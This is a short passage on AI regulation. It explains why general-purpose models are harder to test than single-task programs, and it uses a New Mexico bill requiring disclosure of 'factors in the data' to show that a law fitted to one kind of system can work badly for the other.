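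Generality still matters to regulators because it affects how they can test a system. Wang and colleagues explain that a program built for one task has a clear target, a limited range of inputs and known correct answers, so evaluators can reproduce one another's results. A general model has no single task to test, and its benchmark scores may be a poor guide to how it performs in a particular job. Laws written for one kind of system can therefore work badly for the other. A New Mexico bill, for example, would require disclosure of the "factors in the data" behind an AI system's outputs. A lender could list the factors in a credit-scoring program, such as income and missed payments, but the developer of a general language model has no comparable list.
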